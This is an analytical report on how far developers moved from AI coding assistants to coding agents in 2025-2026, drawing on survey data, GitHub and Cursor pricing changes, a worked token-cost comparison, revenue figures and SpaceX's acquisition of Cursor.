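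JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives a better idea of how much people rely on agents. The company asked the same respondents what percentage of their work code from the previous month was "fully generated by AI agents", written with some AI assistance, or written without AI. It then statistically grouped people with similar answers.

| Group | Share of developers | Average share of code fully generated by agents |
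|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% |

Nearly everyone in JetBrains' sample used agents, but fewer than a third had agents write most of their code. These are respondents' own estimates, and few developers keep a record of which lines an agent wrote.

### Developers who have only assistants

Agents already write a large part of the code for the 47% in the middle group, so these people aren't holdouts. Stack Overflow's April survey gives a better count of people who use assistants but not agents. In that survey, 16% said they didn't use agents but did use "other AI-assisted technology that is not autonomous". Another 4% planned to use agents, and 21% used no AI at all.

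The trend is harder to establish because Stack Overflow's chart may have the wrong labels on two of its 2025 bars. The chart shows an assistant-only share of 37% in 2025, which is almost exactly the share that Computing reports as having no intention of adopting agents.

Stack Overflow (2025) also asked about AI tools in general, which gives an estimate that doesn't depend on those labels. The answers for daily, weekly and less frequent use add up to 78.5%. Subtracting the 31% who used agents leaves 47.5% who used AI without agents.

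| | Mid-2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use agents | 31% | 59% |
| Use AI but not agents | 47.5% | 16–20% |
| Use no AI | 21.5% | 21–25% |

The ranges for 2026 depend on whether the people who planned to use agents already used other AI tools. The share using no AI hardly changed, so the growth in agents seems to have come mostly from people who already had an assistant. Among AI users, the proportion with an agent rose from about 39% to at least 75% in ten months. If satisfaction with assistants was keeping people from using agents in mid-2025, most of them had started using agents by the end of that period.

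The calculation assumes that the two samples were similar, though the second was much smaller. It also compares two groups of people rather than the same people at two dates. Neither Stack Overflow nor JetBrains reports following individuals between surveys or asking agent users what they used before. METR's ten returning developers come closest to a panel, but METR measured their speed and doesn't report when they moved from one kind of tool to another.

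Some developers use AI but no specialised coding tool. JetBrains (2026) found that in January 2026, 90% of developers regularly used some AI tool at work and 74% used one made for programming, which leaves 16% with only general tools such as ChatGPT. The share was nearly the same in Stack Overflow's later survey. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% of respondents used no AI tools, so about 17% used AI but had ticked neither assistants nor agents. None of these surveys separately counts people who use only inline completion.

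### Several tools at once

Many developers use chat alongside their coding tools. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents, 62.5% used chat tools, and 82.8% used AI of any kind, so at least 45.6% used both chat and coding tools (65.9 + 62.5 − 82.8). This fits the earlier evidence that developers add new tools without giving up the old ones, although the survey doesn't show how many combine completion with agents.

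Using several coding products seems to be less common. In JetBrains' survey, the shares of developers using each of the seven main products, from Claude Code at 39% to Google's Antigravity at 6%, add up to 110%, or an average of 1.1 products per developer. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report on the same survey, also lists the ChatGPT and Claude chatbots at 17% and 16%, which brings the average to about 1.4. The true average must be somewhat higher, since these figures leave out less popular tools. One product may also include completion, chat and an agent.

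In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 69% of agent users had a single agent in their workflow, so the large teams of agents described earlier were still unusual.

### Copilot users, juniors and regions

Developers who stay with assistants are the best remaining case for the substitution hypothesis. Some of them may be among the people whose main tool is Copilot, which began as autocomplete. Only 13% of these Copilot users have agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with 28% for Cursor, 32% for Claude Code and 42% for Codex, according to ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*, a Japanese report on JetBrains' results.

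Satisfied Copilot users may be ignoring the agent in their editor. But developers who wanted to use agents heavily may also have left Copilot. Those who still had it as their main tool would then be less enthusiastic about agents, even if Copilot had no effect on their views. Copilot's share in JetBrains' surveys fell from 29% to 21% in a year, while Claude Code's rose from 18% to 39% between January and mid-2026.

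Heavy use of agents is also more common among experienced developers. A quarter of developers with six or more years of experience have agents write over 80% of their code, compared with 18% of those with one or two years. The juniors started work when chat assistants were already common, and they write more of their code with AI assistance than seniors do. They may have formed habits that make agents less appealing. They may also have less freedom to choose their tools, or find it harder to check an agent's work.

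About a third of developers in China, Japan and South Korea have agents write most of their code, twice the share in Europe and the UK. Developers in Japan and Europe can buy much the same models, so employers, costs or attitudes probably account for some of the gap.

### Satisfaction, distrust, cost and company rules

None of these surveys asked people without agents whether their assistant was good enough. At most, the 16% of Stack Overflow's April sample who used only non-autonomous AI were still avoiding agents for that reason, and some of them will have had other reasons. The experiment by Chen and colleagues remains the only direct evidence that assistant users may prefer what they have. Some people may also avoid agents because they like writing code. In JetBrains' full 2026 report, 46% of developers said AI had made them feel less ownership of the code.

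Distrust has more support as a reason for not using agents. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 47% strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents and 44% said the same of security, down from 57% and 56% a year earlier. But these answers include people who use agents. Many users deal with their doubts by supervising agents, with 60% blocking them from making changes without approval and 63% rarely or never letting them run entirely on their own. Distrust therefore affects how people use agents, but it may not explain why some people use them and others don't.

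Developers who reject agents because of mistakes could accept them as models improve, although a good assistant raises the standard an agent has to meet. Reviewing is also a burden. IT之家 reports that 58% of developers in JetBrains' survey spend more time reviewing AI's output and 42% spend more time correcting or rewriting it.

Cost seems to be less of a barrier than it was. The share of respondents who called it one fell from 53% in 2025 to 38% in April 2026. Three-quarters of executives, who are more likely than developers to control the budget, disagreed that cost was a barrier. Cost may have more influence on how much people use agents than on whether they use them. JetBrains suggests that Codex attracts heavy users partly because it has offered higher usage limits for the money.

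There is little evidence on whether company rules limit developers' use of AI. In Stack Overflow's survey, at least half of the respondents in each job group disagreed that IT or security policy was a barrier, but the chart gives identical figures for students and engineering managers, so some of the figures are probably wrong. In JetBrains' survey, 54% of developers in small organisations said that more than 80% of their colleagues used AI, compared with 37% in large ones. Stricter rules in large organisations could explain the difference, but so could older and more complicated code.

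Employers can also push people towards AI. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from Google's research programme on software teams, includes a question on how far people feel that using AI at work is mandatory. A developer whose manager expects her to use an agent counts as an agent user in all of these surveys, even if she would prefer autocomplete.

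## Prices, subscriptions and revenue as evidence of demand

Spending is a stricter test of demand than survey answers, because a buyer has decided that the tool is worth its price. But most vendors sell completion, chat and agents in one subscription, so it is often hard to tell which one the buyer wanted.

### Copilot's price from 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, Copilot cost $10 a month and offered only code completion. GitHub later added chat and agent mode to its paid plans without raising that price. To limit its costs, it gave each plan a monthly allowance of "premium requests".

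GitHub (2026) announced in April that this system was "no longer sustainable". A quick chat question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost the customer the same amount, and GitHub had been absorbing much of the expense. From 1 June 2026, each plan instead included a monthly allowance of "AI Credits". Customers spend these credits on the tokens they use, at each model's published price, and can buy more when they run out. Completions and next edit suggestions don't use credits.

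| Plan | Monthly price per user | Monthly credits | Credits in June–August 2026 for existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $39 |
| Business | $19 | $19 | $30 |
| Enterprise | $39 | $39 | $70 |

A Pro subscriber who uses all her credits gets $10 of model use for $10, so she in effect pays nothing for completion, which was the whole product in 2022. Competition could explain this even if developers still value completion, since it tends to push a product's price towards the cost of providing it, and Amazon had been giving completion to individuals for free since 2023. GitHub can still make money on Pro because many subscribers won't use all their credits and it may pay less than the published prices for its models.

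### What a completion and an agent task cost

Completion costs very little to provide. The prices and task sizes in the example below are invented, except for the 6,000 characters (about 1,500 tokens) of context that Copilot's completion models could take in 2023.

Suppose completion uses a small model that costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, while the agent uses a larger model that costs $3 and $15. With caching, the larger model's provider charges only $0.30 per million for input tokens it has recently processed.

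The agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and runs its loop 40 times. Each pass adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. Because the harness resends the whole history on every pass, the input adds up to 1.96 million tokens, although only 88,000 of those tokens are new.

| | One completion | One agent task |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 1,500 | 88,000 |
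| Repeated input tokens | 0 | 1,872,000 |
| Output tokens | 30 | 20,000 |
| Cost | $0.0005 | $1.13 |

The agent task costs about 2,300 times as much as the completion. Doubling the number of passes to 80 would nearly triple its cost, to $3.19, because the repeated history keeps getting longer.

Agents are hard to sell at a flat price mainly because their cost varies so much between customers. A vendor could cover a high average cost by charging more. Typing speed limits how much autocomplete a developer can use, so even 400 suggestions a day for 20 working days would cost the vendor about $4 a month. With agents, a customer who runs two tasks a month costs about $2, and one who runs 20 every working day costs about $450. A flat price high enough to cover the second customer would drive away the first. In practice, Cursor's top 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of its tokens. GitHub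 now lets a company pool its credits, so that heavy users can use the credits that light users leave.

Cursor changed its pricing in June 2025, a year before GitHub, replacing limits on the number of requests with an allowance for model use. According to Simplify, a jobs site that profiles companies, $20 then bought roughly 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4, or about 9 cents each. Some customers used up their allowance after a few prompts, so those prompts must have cost several dollars each. Cursor's chief executive apologised for explaining the change badly, and the company offered refunds for unexpected charges.

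### Whether metered prices sent users back to completion

GitHub's new billing made additional agent work more expensive for many heavy users, while code completion still cost them nothing extra. If people see the two as substitutes, some of those heavy users should have gone back to doing more of the work themselves with completion.

Some of them probably had to. Under the old system, a subscriber who had used up her premium requests could continue with a cheaper model. GitHub removed that option in June, so a Pro subscriber who has used up her credits and won't buy more can use only completion until the next month. She might then use completion more, even if she would much rather use the agent.

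Researchers could separate these cases better with GitHub's records than with any public source. People with annual Pro plans kept the old request-based pricing until their plans expired, so researchers could compare them with monthly subscribers who had used agents equally heavily before June. If the monthly subscribers then accepted more completions, especially while they still had credits left, that would suggest they chose the lighter tool because of the price. The comparison would be imperfect because GitHub also made some models use up annual subscribers' requests faster from the same date.

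GitHub doesn't seem to have published anything like this. Microsoft's chief executive said that GitHub customers' use of credits on agentic features had more than doubled by October, so metering didn't cause a general drop in agent use, though many individual users could still have cut back.

Customers can also respond to higher prices by giving the agent a cheaper model. In the example above, using the small model would reduce the cost of the same task from $1.13 to 11 cents. 鲍's profile of Cursor on a Chinese financial news site, *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, quotes a Cursor engineer who said that developers had responded extremely well to the low price and speed of Composer, the company's own model. The profile adds that rising AI costs were straining engineering budgets, which made a cheap model more attractive. The engineer was praising his own employer's product, but his account illustrates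 how people can spend less on agents without returning to autocomplete.

Security incidents involving agents may also have given companies a reason to go back to lighter tools in 2026, but revenue would be a poor guide to whether they did. A company that turned agents off and kept completion would still pay $19 a month for each Copilot Business user and leave its credits unused. Falling credit use alongside steady completion use would be a clearer sign, but only GitHub and its customers can see that data. In Stack Overflow's surveys, concern about agents' security fell in the year to April 2026, but those surveys can't show how companies reacted to anything that happened later.

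### Cursor's revenue and usage

Cursor's revenue grew sharply while its customers were moving from Tab to agents. The table shows Cursor's revenue run rates (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) alongside the ratios of Tab users to agent users that Truell reported. The run rates come from Komo's *How much has Anysphere raised?*, a directory entry on Cursor's parent company.

| Date | Annual run rate | Users |
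|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $100 million | |
| March 2025 | | 2.5 Tab users per agent user |
| June 2025 | $500 million | |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | 2 agent users per Tab user |
| June 2026 | About $4 billion | |

These figures are unaudited, and the sources differ a little. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026), by Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the run rate at $65 million in November 2024, $100 million in February 2025 and $200 million in April 2025. 鲍 gives $2.7 billion for mid-2026, so the $4 billion in the last row is uncertain.

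When Cursor's revenue run rate reached $200 million in April 2025, most of its users were probably still relying on Tab, so the business was already large before agents overtook Tab. But about 90% of its $2 billion run rate in February 2026 came from later growth, in roughly the same period as that shift.

The subscription included both Tab and agents, so the first $200 million can't simply be credited to Tab and the rest to agents. Suppose a developer would pay up to $15 a month for Tab and up to $15 for the agent. She buys the $20 subscription because it contains both, and wouldn't buy it for either one alone. Her $20 can't sensibly be credited to just one of them, and splitting it in half would be arbitrary.

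Metered charges are easier to interpret than subscriptions. If a subscriber later pays another $100 a month for model use, nearly all of that is for agents or chat, since Tab uses so little. Growth in Cursor's total revenue could mean that existing customers were spending more on agents, or that people were still signing up for a subscription that bundles agents and chat with Tab. Cursor could help separate the two by publishing how much of its growth came from metered charges and how much from new subscriptions.

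### Revenue from Copilot, Claude Code and Codex

Sacra estimates that Copilot had annual recurring revenue of $400 million in November 2024, shortly before agent mode was released. That would equal about 1.75 million subscriptions if every customer paid the Business price of $19 a month, or 3.3 million at the individual price of $10. Either way, assistants had many paying customers before agents became common.

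Claude Code, which has never offered autocomplete, passed a revenue run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, a year after its preview, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown*. That is more than six times what Copilot was earning after almost two and a half years on the market. Some of Claude Code's revenue comes from subscriptions that also include the Claude chatbot, but the figure is the best evidence that people will pay a lot for an agent without autocomplete.

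Customers seem to pay more per person for coding agents than for autocomplete. Huxiu's comparison with Codex implied that Claude Code had more than 2.4 million weekly users in early 2026, so revenue of $2.5 billion a year would be at most about $87 per user per month. Copilot's plans cost between $10 and $39 a month. Agents save some customers far more work than autocomplete does, which would explain the higher spending, but that spending also has to cover much higher computing costs.

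OpenAI doesn't seem to publish separate revenue for Codex, which it sells largely through ChatGPT subscriptions. Prices may become better evidence of demand if vendors stop selling coding agents through subscriptions. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, expects Anthropic to move away from subscriptions and eventually charge for each completed task, Asianet Newsable reports. Anthropic's revenue would then show how much people were paying for finished work.

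### Did assistant subscriptions fall?

In April 2026, Copilot usage had grown so fast that Microsoft temporarily stopped accepting new customers for several individual plans, according to Neowin's *It's official* (2026). GitHub also paused purchases of Copilot Business by companies that sign up online. This growth is weak evidence that customers still wanted Copilot as an assistant, because agents were causing much of the strain. Assistant subscriptions can't be counted separately, since no major plan still sells completion and chat without an agent.

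Cursor lost customers to Claude Code. 鲍 describes many developers announcing on social media that they had cancelled Cursor and switched. Since Cursor had its own agent by then, they may have moved from one agent to another. Cursor's run rate kept rising, so new customers or higher spending more than made up for the cancellations.

Companies often pay for more than one vendor's tools. Cursor says about 64% of the Fortune 500 use its product, and around three-quarters of its run rate comes from enterprises, according to Komo. Many of these companies presumably have Copilot as well, given how widely Microsoft sells it. Even OpenAI, which makes Codex, is listed as a Cursor customer. But Copilot and Cursor each include both an assistant and an agent, so buying both products doesn't show that a company wanted an assistant from one vendor and an agent from the other.

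### Did assistants pay for agents?

Profits from autocomplete probably didn't pay for the development of agents at Cursor. If they had, that would have strongly supported the foundation hypothesis. 鲍 reports that the company's gross margin was persistently negative, which means the service cost more to provide than customers paid for it, even before counting developers' salaries. Komo reports that the margin became slightly positive only in 2026, well after the agent's release.

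Assistants helped attract the investors who covered the gap. Cursor's valuation rose from $400 million in August 2024 to $2.5 billion that December, when its autocomplete feature, Tab, was still its best-known feature. The valuation reached $29.3 billion by November 2025, but investors could see agents spreading by then, so only the earlier funding is good evidence of what autocomplete contributed.

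Much of Cursor's revenue went to the companies that made its models. An employee quoted by 鲍 said that Cursor once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, but that can't have been true for long. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million. Cursor's run rate at the end of that quarter was $500 million a year, or $125 million a quarter, so even if it had paid all its revenue to Anthropic, it would have provided about 16% of Anthropic's total. The employee may have meant a brief earlier period, or only part of Anthropic's business.

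Anthropic earned a substantial amount from Cursor, a code editor company, before becoming its competitor. 鲍 reports that Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial product. A year after its preview, Claude Code was earning about $500 million a year more than Cursor. In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive told an urgent all-staff meeting that the company had to develop its own models. A version of its Composer model released that May builds on Kimi, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, though Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work itself.

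### SpaceX buys Cursor

Companies that had either a good model or a large base of users valued the one they lacked. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, had plenty of computing power but a weak position in coding. In April it obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, or to pay $10 billion for their joint work. In a post quoted by The American Bazaar, SpaceX mentioned Cursor's product and its "distribution to expert software engineers". Tunguz, a venture investor, similarly explained the deal by saying that Cursor had distribution and xAI had computing power, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had both, along with their own models.

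SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor in June, and Fortune (2026) reported that it wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Jules. The price supports the part of the foundation hypothesis about customers, though SpaceX was also buying Cursor's engineers and its agent.

It was also getting data. According to 鲍, Musk wrote in a post that recent versions of xAI's model, Grok, had improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor data. This is better evidence that data from a coding tool can improve a model than the earlier product record offered, although Musk was promoting both products and gave no test results in the post. Most of the useful data may have come from agent sessions, which came after the assistant phase, rather than from Tab.

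### OpenAI's withdrawal and return

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new ones before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The agreement with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

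Michael Truell, now an executive at SpaceX, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%. But Simplify, summarising a Wired report, says Cursor was one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of the year, and that OpenAI had estimated it would bring in more than $1 billion in annualised revenue. Traffic and spending are different measures, and Truell had good reason to play down the loss of access to OpenAI's models.

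Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that developers could have partly avoided the cutoff by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paying OpenAI directly, but this would have worked only for chat and supervised agents, not for Tab or background agents. Developers could also have installed OpenAI's Codex extension in Cursor, which would have let them keep using the editor while the agent's revenue went to OpenAI. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that OpenAI's decision made access to models a competitive weapon and would push companies to combine models and harnesses more tightly.

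After that prediction, on 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" on 30 November, and two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models in the editor. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections for how others use its models and their output.

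Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI hasn't fully explained the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public. If so, Cursor's large user base gave it some bargaining power even with OpenAI, which has its own popular agent. Windsurf had been in a weaker position when Anthropic cut its supply of Claude models in 2025.

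Customer spending on Cursor may now be harder to track. SpaceX's AI revenue rose to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $813 million a year earlier. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that SpaceX attributed the increase partly to Cursor and partly to cloud contracts and wider use of Grok, but the article gives no separate figure for Cursor.
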